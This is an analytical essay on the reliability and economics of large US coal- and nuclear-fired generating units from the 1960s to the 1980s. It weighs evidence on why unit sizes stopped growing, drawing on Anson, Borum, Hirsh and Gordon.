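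The opposite calculation gives the large units as few once-through boilers as the small ones had. This raises their average availability by only 1.5 points, but the large drum units had a run of very long generator outages unrelated to their boilers. They lost 389 hours a year to generator outages, against 138 for the large once-through units. If they had lost only 138 hours, they would have been available almost 78% of the time, and the calculation would attribute about 3.4 points to boiler type. The move to once-through boilers, most of them supercritical, probably accounts for between a third and a half of the decline.

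Borum tried to separate the effects of size and supercritical pressure statistically, using the performance of 84 coal units of 310 to 1,300 MW in their second to fourth years. Larger units were significantly less reliable. He found no clear separate effect of supercritical pressure, but his equation had 28 explanatory variables for those 84 units, so he could easily have missed an effect. In a study he surveyed, Joskow and Rose noted that the larger supercritical units performed especially poorly.

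Nuclear plants offer a partial check on whether size itself mattered, since they burn no coal and do not use supercritical steam. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff reported in Rain magazine that nuclear units below 800 MW averaged a capacity factor of 64% through 1976, while larger ones averaged 50%. That fits an effect of size, but radiation and safety rules also limited reactor output and complicated repairs. Anson had criticized Komanoff's earlier work for relying on capacity factors, but that objection is weaker for nuclear units, because their cheap fuel gave utilities a reason to run them whenever they could.

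### Age, coal and thin design margins

The age of individual units explains little of the gap in availability between large and smaller units. Many of the large units were new, and new machines usually have faults that owners correct in the first few years. But in Anson's November report, units over 600 MW had an availability of 72.1% when they were one to four years old and 73.6% when they were four to ten. Units of 200–389 MW in the older group reached 82.6%, nine points more than the large units of the same age.

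The age of the design may have mattered more. According to Anson's June report, utilities ordered many custom features for each plant, and engineers often changed established practice without enough testing. The engineers then did the remaining development work on the finished plant, at the utility's expense. Several utilities had to remove large areas of boiler tubing because the designers had misjudged how much heat it would absorb.

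Coal explains less of the drop in availability than many operators believed. Plant staff often blamed slag and ash for disproportionate trouble in large boilers, but in the largest class, units that burned only coal had an availability of 72.2%, compared with 73.5% for units burning mixed or other fuels. Between the smallest and largest classes, availability fell by 11 percentage points for coal-only units, about the same as for the others. Oil-fired units in the largest class averaged 82.8%, but that average covers only six unit-years.

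Schmalensee and Joskow (1986), also summarized by Borum, followed 71 subcritical coal units from 1969 to 1977 and found that changes in the heat content, moisture, ash and sulfur of a unit's coal had no detectable effect on its performance. Coal quality may still have mattered, because the study compared each unit only with itself. If a boiler was badly matched to its coal from the start, it would have performed poorly every year, and the comparison would have missed the problem.

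Anson's meetings suggest that such mismatches were common. Utilities were burning coal with more ash and less heat than their boilers' designers had assumed, so they had to burn more of it. Many then had to keep every pulverizer running to reach full power, which left no spare and no time for proper maintenance. Overloaded pulverizers ground the coal too coarsely, and the larger particles could still be burning when they stuck to the tubes, adding to the slag.

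Designers could have allowed for poor coal with extra pulverizers, a larger furnace and wider gaps between tubes, but all of these cost money. Anson writes that boiler makers were competing fiercely when they sold many of these units, and that commercial pressure often overrode engineering judgment.

Designers also adopted some features mainly to save money, even though larger units didn't require them. Pressurized furnaces pushed hot gas and ash out through any leak, and many utilities later paid to convert them to the older balanced-draft system, which keeps the furnace slightly below outside pressure. Air heaters with horizontal shafts had structural problems that Anson thought designers should have foreseen.

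No one measured design margins across size classes, so their share of the decline is unknown, but it could be considerable. In Schmalensee and Joskow's sample of units from 218 to 709 MW, estimated equivalent availability ranged from 60% to 97%. That spread is far wider than the gap between the size classes, though some of it is probably estimation error. A unit's design, construction and operation may have mattered at least as much as its size.

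### Large units improved after 1970

Anson's November report shows that large units narrowed the reliability gap with smaller ones, which suggests that size alone did not determine reliability. The following figures cover units with steam at 1,000°F or above, which make up nearly the whole sample.

| Unit size (MW) | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–389 | 84.8% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
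| 390–599 | 80.8% | 79.6% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 76.7% |
| 600 and over | 70.0% | 73.4% | 72.0% | 74.3% | 74.1% |

The gap between the largest and smallest classes shrank from 14.8 points to 7.8 because the large units improved by 4.1 points and the small ones declined by 2.9. Anson suggests that some of the small units were wearing out and that utilities sent repair crews to the large units first. The number of large units in the sample grew from 27 to 74 over the same years, so the class improved even as many new machines were added to it.

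He credits the rise in availability more to better designs than to the aging of individual plants. The availability of large units between one and four years old rose from 66.8% in 1970 to 74.4% in 1974, so the newer machines were starting out in better condition. Older large units showed no such gain, although there were only four of them in 1970.

The trend is less impressive than it looks because most of the rise came between 1970 and 1971. The gain over the next three years was only 0.7 points. The starting point may also have been unusually low. The few large units that ran before 1970 had high availability, probably because makers and owners gave them special attention.

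Large units had 277 fewer hours of forced outages in 1974 than in 1970. Turbines and generators each accounted for about 100 hours of that reduction, but boilers barely improved, causing 673 hours of outages in 1970 and 669 in 1974. Makers could correct a bad blade or seal design and fit the new version to every machine that had the old one. Boiler tubes failed in so many different ways that no single correction could have had the same effect.

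Figures for the rest of the decade suggest that the remaining penalty depended on where a utility started. Borum reproduces Joskow and Schmalensee's published averages for 1971–80, which are equivalent availabilities and so lower than plain availability.

| Unit size (MW) | Equivalent availability, 1971–80 |
|---|---|
| 100–199 | 83.1% |
| 200–299 | 80.3% |
| 300–399 | 73.9% |
| 400–599 | 72.0% |
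| 600–799 | 69.3% |
| 800 and over | 68.5% |

Equivalent availability drops most steeply, by 6.4 points, at about 300 MW, and declines much more gently above that. On these averages, a 900 MW unit had about 3.5 points less equivalent availability than a 500 MW unit, and almost 12 points less than a 250 MW unit.

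## When did lower availability cancel the savings from size?

If a larger unit is 15% less available than a smaller one, it has to be at least 15% cheaper per kilowatt, or its owner pays more for each kilowatt that is ready to run. The comparison uses

capital cost per available kilowatt = construction cost per kilowatt ÷ availability

A 300 MW unit that costs $100 per kW and is available 85.9% of the time, the average for its class in 1964–73, costs $116 per available kW. The table compares it with an 800 MW unit that is available 72.9% of the time, under several of the power laws for construction cost.

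| Scale exponent | Cost per kW at 800 MW | Compared with 300 MW | Cost per available kW at 800 MW | Compared with 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Simpson) | $78 | 22% lower | $107 | 8% lower |
| 0.83 | $85 | 15% lower | $116 | the same |
| 0.854 (Ling) | $87 | 13% lower | $119 | 2% higher |
| 0.9 (top of Phung's range) | $91 | 9% lower | $124 | 7% higher |

The break-even exponent comes from

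1 + ln(72.9 ÷ 85.9) ÷ ln(800 ÷ 300) = 0.83

Most estimates for whole coal plants lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The break-even point falls within that range, so nobody could have determined from construction costs alone whether lower availability cancelled the savings from size.

In the averages for 1971–80, equivalent availability dropped most steeply at about 300 MW, so going from 250 to 350 MW saved money only if the cost-scaling exponent was below 0.75. Going from 350 to 900 MW lowered availability by only another 5.4 points, so it saved money at any exponent below 0.92. A utility that had already accepted the reliability of a 350 MW unit therefore had fairly good reason to build larger ones.

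### What the simple comparison leaves out

Fuel makes little difference if Wills was right that efficiency hardly improved above 250 MW. Capital is about 40% of the cost of power, so an 8% saving or a 7% loss on capital changes the total by only about 3%. Borum puts labor at 10%. With Ling's exponent, the 800 MW unit needs 29% less labor per available kilowatt, which saves about 3% of the total. Overall, the larger unit is between 6% cheaper and no cheaper. This range probably overstates its advantage, since frequent breakdowns also add repair work.

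Dividing a unit's capital cost by its availability values each lost kilowatt-hour at the unit's own capital cost, but replacing that power can cost more. For a unit built in 1970 at $150 per kW, with annual charges of 15%, the capital cost is about 0.35 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.55 cents in 1977 money. The utilities that Anson met paid $100,000 to $300,000 a day to replace a large unit's output, which is 0.5 to 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour at 800 MW. The simple comparison is therefore about right where replacement power was cheap, but it understates the cost of the large unit's outages where the utility had to run old oil-fired plants instead.

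It also treats all outages alike, although a utility can plan for a steady small loss much more easily than for a rare large one.

### Why one large unit needs more reserve than several small ones

A utility can buy 1,000 MW as one unit or as five units of 200 MW. If every unit is broken down 10% of the time, it loses 100 MW on average either way. With one unit, however, it loses either nothing or everything. With five units that fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them are down is

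(number of ways to choose *k* units from 5) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5 − k)

The first two columns of results use a 10% forced outage rate for both sizes. The last two use the rates that utilities reported, which were 4.9% for 200–389 MW units and 16.5% for units of 600 MW and over.

| Capacity lost | Five units, 10% rate | One unit, 10% rate | Five units, 4.9% rate | One unit, 16.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
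| 200 MW or more | 41% | 10% | 22% | 16.5% |
| 400 MW or more | 8.1% | 10% | 2.2% | 16.5% |
| 600 MW or more | 0.86% | 10% | 0.11% | 16.5% |
| 800 MW or more | 0.05% | 10% | 0.003% | 16.5% |
| All 1,000 MW | 0.001% | 10% | 0.00003% | 16.5% |

With five units, at least one is out of order much more often than a single unit would be, but usually only one of the five is out at a time. At the 10% outage rate, the utility loses 600 MW or more for about 75 hours a year with five units and 876 hours with one. The smallest percentages are too low for a real plant, because a frozen coal pile or a blade defect common to all five machines can stop several at once.

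The penalty shrinks as a system grows. The next table shows the share of capacity a system must hold in reserve so that breakdowns exceed the reserve no more than 1% of the time. It assumes that all units in a system are the same size and that each is broken down 10% of the time.

| Total capacity | Spare capacity with 200 MW units | Spare capacity with 1,000 MW units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 40% | 100% |
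| 10,000 MW | 20% | 40% |
| 50,000 MW | 15% | 20% |

With more units, the share out of service at any moment stays closer to the 10% average, so the extra reserve for large units falls from 60 percentage points to 20 and then to 5. Utilities gained this reduction by pooling.

### How much load can a new unit carry?

Planners needed a version of this calculation for a single purchase. Kahn (1991), in *Electric Utility Planning and Regulation*, explains one that L. L. Garver of General Electric published in 1966. Planners commonly aimed for a system that would run short of capacity on no more than one day in ten years. Garver calculated how much extra demand a new unit allowed the system to serve without raising that risk. He called this the unit's effective load-carrying capability:

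effective capacity = C − m × ln[(1 − f) + f × e^(C ÷ m)]

Here *C* is the unit's rating, *f* is its forced outage rate, and *m* is roughly the number of megawatts of extra reserve that cuts the system's risk of a shortage to 37% of what it was. When *m* is much larger than *C*, the effective capacity approaches C × (1 − f), so the only remaining penalty is for the unit's own outage rate.

In Kahn's account of Garver's data, the first 600 MW unit on a system could carry load equal to only 60.4% of its rating. The fifth could carry 84.7%, because by then the system had the reserves and mix of units to cope with losing one. If the outage rate was 10%, these percentages correspond to *m* values of about 180 and 650 MW.

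With *m* at 200 MW and a 10% outage rate, a 1,000 MW unit adds 449 MW of effective capacity, while five 200 MW units together add 841 MW. With *m* at 600 MW, the figures are 786 and 884 MW.

The same formula can replace availability in the comparison between 300 and 800 MW units. At the reported forced outage rates and an *m* of 600 MW, the 300 MW unit's effective capacity is 94% of its rating, and the 800 MW unit's is 72%. Even with the favorable exponent of 0.75, the 800 MW unit then costs 2% more per effective kilowatt than the 300 MW unit. In a pool so large that the reserve penalty disappears, it costs 11% less. The size of the pool could therefore matter as much as the choice between optimistic and pessimistic exponents.

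Garver's formula also shows how slow growth in demand hurt large units. A fast-growing utility could expect to buy five machines of a new size and average the poor performance of the first over all five, but a utility that needed only one or two bought only the early machines, which had the lowest effective capacity.

### What planners took into account

Engineers had studied the best size for a unit long before these reliability figures existed. Kirchmayer, Mellor and colleagues did so at General Electric in *An Investigation of the Economic Size of Steam-Electric Generating Units* (1955). In a technical discussion that year, a participant warned that unit size had outpaced metallurgy. A calculation of reserves could not address this warning, because it takes the outage rate as given, and larger machines might push that rate up.

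Ling's 1964 study, by contrast, assumed that the breakdown rate did not depend on a unit's size, according to Roth. Ling included the penalty for the extra reserve that larger units needed, but left out the penalty for more frequent breakdowns. He had little evidence about breakdowns in large units, since very few above 500 MW had run for long by then.

Utilities were slow to include even the reserve penalty in ordinary purchasing decisions. They usually compared projects by their cost per kilowatt-hour at the plant, which leaves out any differences in their effect on reserves. Kahn writes that the link between size and outages became clear only in the 1970s. He dates one of the first published comparisons using effective capacity to 1979, six years after the 1,300 MW units began running.

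### Did large units cost less to build?

The most detailed study of construction costs is by Joskow and Rose, published in its final version in 1985. According to Borum's summary, they studied 411 coal units ranging from 100 to 1,300 MW and estimated how cost per kilowatt varied with size within each of four classes of steam pressure. They also controlled for the year, local wages, pollution equipment, whether the unit was the first on its site, and the experience of the firm that designed it.

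Supercritical units cost more to build than subcritical ones up to about 600 MW and less above that. A utility could get the full saving from size only by switching to supercritical steam as it moved to larger units, but supercritical boilers broke down more often. A supercritical unit also cost about 15% less when its designer had average experience with the type than when the designer had none, so the first buyers paid more than later ones.

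These costs exclude interest during construction. Large units generally took longer to build, so the full saving was probably smaller than the estimates imply.

Borum's more basic objection was that a study that ignores reliability may mistake low quality for economies of scale if large units were also less reliable. A machine with thin tubes and no spare pumps is cheap to build but breaks down often. Komanoff's study of coal units that entered service in 1972–77 gives this some support. Units built by American Electric Power, which had a reputation for reliable and efficient units, cost 18% more than comparable ones. Those of the Southern Company, another large utility group, had the opposite reputation and cost 15% less than others in the Southeast. Size itself had no significant effect on cost in his results.

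Schmalensee and Joskow included reliability in their study of subcritical units. They found that doubling a unit's size lowered its cost per kilowatt by 10 to 12%, which implies an exponent of 0.82 to 0.85, almost exactly at the break-even point. But in their preferred estimates, neither size nor reliability had a statistically significant effect.

### Borum's estimate of the trade-off

Borum treated cost and reliability as a joint choice. For his 84 coal units, which entered service between 1964 and 1974, he estimated two equations together. In one, cost per kilowatt depended on size, reliability and steam pressure. In the other, reliability depended on size, pressure and cost. He then calculated the capital cost of each kilowatt-hour for a unit that ran whenever it was available. One of his sets of estimates gives these costs, in cents per kilowatt-hour:

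| Equivalent availability | 300 MW, subcritical | 500 MW, subcritical | 800 MW, supercritical | 1,300 MW, supercritical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.36 | 4.73 |

The cost falls steadily with size at 60% availability, but at 90% it is lowest for the smallest unit and rises steeply with size. Borum concluded that capital cost per kilowatt-hour was almost always lowest for units of 300–400 MW at 85 to 90% availability. Units of 800 MW or more were also cheap at only 60 to 70% availability.

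The corners of the table are hard to believe. They imply that a 300 MW unit costs $472 per kW to build if it is available 60% of the time, but only $132 if it is available 90%. Borum found this relationship unexpected. It may reflect troubled projects that cost too much to build and then ran poorly, and it is not a guide to what reliability costs. The equations also extrapolate to combinations that hardly existed, such as a 1,300 MW unit with 90% availability.

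The combination he recommended was also uncommon. Units of 300–399 MW averaged 73.9% in 1971–80, well short of 85%. Utilities would have had to buy better units of that size and run them better to get the costs he describes.

The middle of the table is more useful because large units achieved close to 70%. In Borum's full results, the capital cost of supercritical units at that level is between 0.338 and 0.358 cents at every size from 600 to 1,300 MW, a spread of 6%. The minimum is at about 900 MW, but the curve is too flat for the exact position to matter much.

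Two other studies that Borum reviews combined construction cost with availability and fuel. Perl studied 245 coal units built between 1965 and 1980 and found that the cost of power from subcritical units was basically constant above 200 MW. Power from supercritical units kept getting cheaper as size increased, and became cheaper than power from subcritical units at about 800 MW. Houldsworth (1985) examined 32 coal plants and found that total cost was lowest between 150 and 250 MW and rose moderately above that. His minimum is less certain than Perl's result because he used industry averages for availability, which combine units with different fuels, pressures and duties.

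### How large did a utility have to be?

Christensen and Greene (1976), in *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, compared the generating costs of utility companies, rather than individual machines, in 1955 and 1970. Their cost equation allowed economies of scale to shrink as a company grew. In 1955 nearly all utilities could still have lowered their cost per kilowatt-hour by being larger. By 1970 most electricity came from companies so large that further growth would have lowered that cost little, if at all. A 2019 replication by Bernstein and Parmeter, which covered 1955 to 1996, also found that economies of scale declined.

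According to Huettner and Landon (1978), in *Electric Utilities*, the economies of scale that Christensen and Greene found ended at 19.8 billion kWh a year, or about 3,800 MW of capacity. They objected that Christensen and Greene's study covered only generation, about half of a utility's costs, and did not allow for differences in fuel or in how fully companies used their plants. In their own study of 74 mainly fossil-fueled utilities in 1971, operating costs per kilowatt-hour were lowest for companies with 1,600 MW of capacity, and investment per kilowatt was lowest at 3,100 MW. A 9,000 MW company invested $8 more per kilowatt than a 3,100 MW company.

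That last difference may have had little to do with company size. Huettner and Landon noted that American Electric Power and some other large utilities had often bought supercritical, double-reheat machines with two shafts, which cost more to build but did not lower operating costs as expected.

Both studies measure the size of companies, so neither can identify the best size for a unit. A 3,800 MW utility could own nineteen 200 MW units or three of about 1,270 MW, and its reserve needs would be very different in each case. The results do show that by 1970 most customers had little to gain from a bigger utility, which weakens one argument for the biggest machines.

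A utility could also build a big plant without big units. *Flexibility of scale in large conventional coal fired power plant* (1981) argues that plants of 1,500 to 5,000 MW built from 400 to 600 MW units kept the advantages of a large site and were easier to fit into a system's plans.

### The range in which size made little difference

Perl's results, Borum's estimates at realistic availability, and the calculation per available kilowatt all indicate that unit size had little effect on the cost of power between about 300 and 800 MW, probably less than 10% in either direction. The studies agree less about which size was cheapest. Houldsworth's minimum is below 250 MW, Borum's preferred range is 300–400 MW, and costs for Perl's supercritical units were still falling with size at 800 MW.

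The shallow curve is fairly well established, since different samples and methods lead to it, but it describes units on large, well-connected systems. For a utility that had to supply its own reserve, the best size was nearer the bottom of the range, or below it. The evidence is limited above 1,000 MW because there were few units that large, and most statistical estimates at that size depend on the shape of an equation fitted mainly to smaller machines.

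## Did technology, hasty design or the economy of the 1970s stop the growth?

Because costs varied so little between 300 and 800 MW, a fairly small change in reliability, interest rates or expected demand could decide whether a utility ordered a bigger unit. All three changed between about 1965 and 1975. The best evidence about what stopped the growth is the order in which they changed and which plants suffered first.

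### The case for technological stasis

In *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989), Hirsh argues that the industry's long success led to its decline. Generating technology stalled in the late 1960s, but most managers did not recognize how serious this was, or did not want to believe it, and concentrated on finance and public relations instead. In his later essay, Hirsh borrows Thomas Hughes's term "momentum" for the mass of equipment, organizations and attitudes that keeps a large system moving in one direction. Engineers, investors and regulators had all come to expect each new plant to produce cheaper power than the last.

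Better technology had also protected customers from rising costs, because gains in efficiency could offset increases in the price of coal or in wages. Once plants stopped improving, utilities had to pass such increases on to customers. The industry had therefore already lost its main way of cutting costs when the oil shock came in 1973.

Figures in the economist Robert Gordon's *Forward into the Past* fit this sequence. Relative to other prices, electricity became 2.1% cheaper each year from 1963 to 1968, then 0.5% more expensive each year from 1968 to 1973. New coal plants also became less efficient. In their first full year, the plants of 1963–67 used an average of 9,500 Btu of fuel per kWh, compared with 9,900 for those of 1968–72 and 10,500 for those of 1973–77.

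The price figures are weaker evidence than the heat rates because fuel and borrowing costs also affect prices. A more basic problem is that units kept getting larger after efficiency stalled. The record unit size rose from 1,000 MW in 1965 to 1,300 MW in 1973, so stasis describes the end of falling costs better than the end of growth in size.

The claim about managers' beliefs is harder to test. Hirsh's book collects forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s of steady advances in temperature, pressure and size. But Simpson, who gave the 1966 warning, headed Westinghouse's utility business, so at least one industry leader saw the problem.

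Issues in Science and Technology's *Unleashing Innovation in Electricity Generation* offers a different explanation, that regulated monopolies had no incentive to adopt better technology. This may help explain why utilities stayed with large steam units after the problems appeared. It can't explain why progress stopped in the 1960s, because the same kind of monopoly had been buying steadily better machines for half a century.

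### Selling the next size before the last one had run

Before the Second World War, makers usually corrected the faults in one design before attempting the next. According to Gordon, who draws on Hirsh's book here, they then switched to design by extrapolation, planning each advance before they had operating experience with the previous one. Utilities, which were struggling to keep up with demand, pushed them to do it.

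Makers could hardly have waited when units were growing so fast. The record size rose by about 14% a year from 1953 to 1965, and a large unit arrived about five years after the utility ordered it. Since 1.14⁵ is 1.93, a utility ordering a future record-holder was buying a machine almost twice as large as any then running. It was 2.5 times as large as any that had run for two years.

Steam conditions advanced in the same way. Invention & Technology's *Eddystone Station Unit #1* states that experience at Philo 6 had shown supercritical plants would work. But Eddystone started up only three years after Philo, so its designers probably made most of their decisions before Philo had run for long, if at all.

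According to Gordon, more caution could have reduced problems such as unstable turbines, twisted and cracked blades, and furnaces clogged with ash. These problems cost owners money through lost output, maintenance and replacement parts, so the real cost of a 1960s unit was higher than its purchase price.

Wise uses the term "dislocations of scale" for problems that appear only at a larger size, and notes that GE's turbine business had run into them in 1903 and 1919. Charlie Elston, a leading GE turbine engineer, told Wise the business had learned that trouble comes from moving "so fast that you can't benefit from experience".

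### GE's 20% rule and Westinghouse's bolder approach

According to Lee and Loftness, GE limited each increase in size to 20% as part of a strategy based on reliability. It also recorded failures at customers' plants, stationed reliability engineers in the field and invested heavily in materials research. Westinghouse was bolder on size and competed on cost with new, cheaper designs. It also claimed to lead in efficiency.

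GE's 20% rule was less cautious than it sounds, because it limited how much could go wrong in any one step, but GE could still have several untested steps in progress at once. Growing from 213 to 1,300 MW takes ten steps of 20%. If a maker had waited five years for each machine to enter service and two more to learn from it, those steps would have taken 70 years, from 1953 to 2023.

The reliability strategy appears to have been more successful. Lee and Loftness report that GE held two-thirds of the market for a long period. Utilities considered reliability when they chose a supplier but would not pay much extra for it, because it was hard to measure and no maker guaranteed it.

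A GE sales brochure claimed that if a competitor's turbine was a few percent less available, the customer could not afford to take it for free. That was true only for utilities with the most expensive replacement power. Four percentage points of availability is about 15 days a year, and replacing the lost power cost $1.5 to $4.4 million at the prices that Anson's utilities reported. At Simpson's $18 per kW, the turbine-generator for an 800 MW unit cost about $14 million, or $28 million in 1977 money. With annual charges of 15%, getting it for free would have saved about $4 million a year.

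Wise reports a stronger claim by Don Craig, who ran GE's turbine division. Around 1970, Craig said that GE's reliability and efficiency had won orders against competitors whose prices were 35% lower. This may still be consistent with Lee and Loftness, because a turbine-generator was only about a tenth of a plant's cost, and choosing GE's would have added less than 4% to the total.

Market share is not good evidence that smaller steps produced better machines. GE had dominated the market long before units began to grow quickly, and Lee and Loftness do not compare outage rates for similar GE and Westinghouse machines. Carl Higgs of the La Cygne plant, one of the plant managers Gordon interviewed, had a unit from each maker. He called the Westinghouse unit "supertroublesome" and said its turbine blades kept "falling out", while the GE unit, of roughly the same size, was much more reliable. But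 the GE unit was four years newer and burned low-sulfur coal. Westinghouse officials later attributed part of their turbine problems to spending too little on research in the 1960s, which suggests that step size was not the only difference between the makers.

GE was less cautious with nuclear plants. From 1963 it sold complete "turnkey" plants at fixed prices, quoting $45.6 million for 300 MW and $103 million for 1,000 MW. Those prices imply a scale exponent of 0.68, lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 that most studies found for coal plants. Karl Cohen, a senior GE nuclear scientist, advised the company to solve the problems at each size before moving to the next. In 1966, before finishing its first 550 MW turnkey plant, GE contracted to build two units of 1,065 MW for TVA. Cost overruns were worse on the later and larger projects, and GE and Westinghouse together lost about a billion dollars on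 their turnkey programs.

The nuclear program is the clearest case of harm from design by extrapolation, because the makers had promised fixed prices and so had to pay when costs exceeded their optimistic estimates. With coal units, outages and repairs spread much of the cost among the utilities.

### Demand, finance and regulation

The economic explanation starts with demand. Higher fuel costs after 1973 forced utilities to raise prices, and customers used less electricity. Hirsh notes that consumption fell in 1974 and 1982 and grew by only about 2% a year from 1973 to 2012.

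Utilities had ordered units for faster demand growth than they got. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 MW in 1973 that planned for 7% annual growth would have ordered enough capacity to serve about 16,100 MW by 1980. If demand grew at 2% instead, it would need to serve only 11,500 MW. The difference equals three and a half Cumberland-sized units, and at 2% a year demand would take another 17 years to reach 16,100 MW.

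Regulation turned this excess capacity into higher prices. Hyman gives the formula that state commissions used, which amounts to

price per kWh = (rate of return × money invested + operating expenses) ÷ kWh sold

If the utility had built everything it planned but sold 28% less power than expected, the capital cost per kilowatt-hour would have been 40% higher. Higher prices discouraged use further, reversing the cycle of lower prices and growing demand that had supported larger units.

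Raising money also became more expensive. According to Hyman, utilities earned 6.45 percentage points more on shareholders' money than bonds paid in 1966. In 1980 they earned 3.8 points less than bonds paid, and their credit ratings had collapsed. He gives only these two years, so the figures don't show how much of the decline came before 1973. In late 1974, *Getting Some Changes Made*, an article in GE's company magazine, Monogram, included a complaint that tight monetary policy had sharply raised interest rates and put "hard-pressed electric utilities" into financial difficulty.

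High interest rates raised the cost of every new plant, and raised it most for those that took longest to build. If a larger unit takes two years longer to build and the utility spends money at a steady rate, the money is tied up for an average of one extra year before it earns anything. That adds 5% to the cost at 5% interest and 10% at 10% interest. At the higher rate, the delay could therefore cancel almost all of the 10 to 12% per kilowatt that Schmalensee and Joskow estimated a utility saved by doubling a unit's size.

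In late 1969, Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required environmental impact statements for federally licensed projects. The government created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. Lee and Loftness add that new review procedures let consumer and special-interest groups take part in decisions about projects. Delays gave utilities a reason to choose smaller units, because they increased interest charges and required utilities to forecast demand further ahead. Pollution rules did not particularly favor small units, since they raised costs at plants of every size.

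Some of the economic pressure came before the oil shock and discouraged research. Leading utilities, such as American Electric Power, had encouraged manufacturers to develop new equipment by promising to buy several units if the first one worked. Lee and Loftness write that this arrangement weakened from the late 1960s, as manufacturers faced antitrust enforcement and foreign competition. Manufacturers examined the returns on their research more closely, and utilities became less willing to promise purchases. A lack of research money may therefore explain part of what looks like a technical limit.

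### Gordon's study of 401 plants

In *Forward into the Past*, Gordon tried to separate these causes using records from 1948 to 1987 for 401 fossil-fueled steam plants. Some were built before 1948. He could follow most of the plants for many years, so he could distinguish changes in each year's new plants from changes in plants already running.

His main equation predicts the number of employees from a plant's size, output, fuel and number of units, with separate trends for the year it opened and the year of observation. Until 1968, each year's new plants needed about 1.5% fewer workers than the previous year's, but after 1968 they needed about 1.7% more. Staffing at existing plants fell by 2.7% a year and then rose by 2% a year.

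The equation allowed these trends to change direction only in 1968, so it could not have shown a turning point in 1965 or 1973. When he instead estimated separate effects for three-year periods, the trend for existing plants still clearly reversed, but the pattern for new plants was less clear.

His table of new plants is more useful for working out when the trouble occurred. It shows capacity factors, which depend on demand as well as reliability, but new and old plants faced the same demand.

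| Period | Average size of new plants (MW) | Capacity factor, new plants | Capacity factor, all plants | Output per employee, new plants (million kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | 347 | 61% | 53% | 29.5 |
| 1966–68 | 651 | 59% | 57% | 39.2 |
| 1969–71 | 578 | 48% | 57% | 33.9 |
| 1972–74 | 862 | 44% | 53% | 30.9 |
| 1975–77 | 749 | 42% | 47% | 30.4 |
| 1978–80 | 818 | 42% | 47% | 18.8 |

The capacity factor of new plants fell by 11 percentage points between 1966–68 and 1969–71, while the average for all plants did not change. Demand was still growing by about 6% a year, and utilities normally run their newest and most efficient plants as much as they can, so breakdowns are the most likely reason for the drop. The average for all plants fell only later, which is what weak demand would cause.

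Coal plants account for the worsening trend in new plants. New plants that burned only oil or gas needed fewer and fewer workers, and improved faster after 1968. Since these plants also used large steam turbines, the trouble more likely came from the boilers, the coal or the pollution controls than from the turbines.

### How much did design contribute?

Gordon then divided the growth in output per employee at coal plants into several causes. The figures are percentage points a year.

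| Cause | 1958–68 | 1968–78 | 1978–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fully plants ran | −0.45 | −1.90 | +1.43 |
| Technical design | +5.54 | −2.55 | −2.26 |
| Operation of existing plants | +1.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Other causes and error | −1.44 | +2.67 | +0.58 |
| Total growth in output per employee | +4.75 | −1.88 | −0.35 |

He concluded that design and operation more than explained the slowdown after 1968, and that how fully plants were used played virtually no role. Yet he ends by listing falling use first among the main causes. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because use fell in the 1970s and partly recovered in the 1980s. Falling use accounts for 1.45 points of the 6.6-point slowdown between 1958–68 and 1968–78, or about a fifth.

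The figure for design is less certain. Gordon includes in it a negative effect of 5.8 points a year in 1968–78, which reflects rising employment at large plants after 1968. If that effect belongs under operation instead, design contributed positively in those years and operation accounts for most of the slowdown. The effect could also include staff that large plants hired to meet pollution rules. Slower growth in plant size directly explains only about 1.4 points.

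The study also measures labor, which Borum put at about a tenth of the cost of power. The study is strong evidence that new coal plants had become harder to run by 1970, but indirect evidence about why utilities stopped ordering larger units.

### What plant managers said

Gordon telephoned 24 plant managers, 12 in 1982 and 12 in 1990, whose plants had far more or far fewer employees than his equation predicted. Sixteen of the plants had unusually many employees, so the group was likely to include troubled plants. He noticed that managers of poor performers blamed outside forces, while managers of good ones credited themselves and their workers.

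Most of the managers thought economies of scale had run out, but they disagreed about at what size. Higgs put the best size for a unit at 600 to 650 MW. Paul Wade, at TVA's 950 MW Bull Run, thought the limit was 1,000 to 1,100 MW. Cathcart, the manager of Homer City in Pennsylvania, blamed the makers for "extrapolating the features of smaller units" and persuading buyers that larger units needed no extra maintenance.

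Maintenance needs could grow years after a unit was installed. The Sammis plant in Ohio added seven units between 1959 and 1971 and employed about 450 people until 1978. Serious problems then developed in the three newest units, and employment rose to 860 by the early 1980s without an increase in capacity.

The interviews also gave Gordon a rough measure of the effect of pollution rules. His trends imply that by 1987 a coal plant needed about 2.4 times the staff that the pre-1968 trend would have predicted. No manager attributed more than 25% of the workforce to pollution control, which would explain at most about a third of the increase. Other rules may also have increased staffing. Jerry Chambers of the Stout plant in Indiana said that repairing a leak under insulation once took two hours but now took two days, because a contractor had to test the air and the plant had to wait for an inspection.

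### Testing regulation and market size

Gordon argues, mainly from dates, that regulation did not cause the original problems. Serious faults appeared in equipment built in the early 1960s, whereas utilities' response to environmental rules is usually dated from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. TVA had already begun building Cumberland by then, so the new rules could not have influenced the decision to make its units 1,300 MW. Gordon accepts that regulation and technical problems both raised costs later in the 1970s, when their effects are hard to separate.

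He also tried to determine whether unit size was limited by technology or by a market that had become too small. He had blamed technology for the small units of the late 1940s. For the 1970s, he reasoned that if weak demand had stopped the growth, units should start growing again once electricity became cheaper again after 1983.

Growth in unit size had not resumed by 1987. Plants that opened in 1986–87 averaged about 920 MW, and those that opened in 1986 averaged 1.5 units each, which implies units of roughly 600 MW. But 1987 was too early for a fair test, because utilities had ordered these units years before 1983. Their existing plants were also running at only 47% of capacity, so even a strong recovery in demand gave them little reason to order more.

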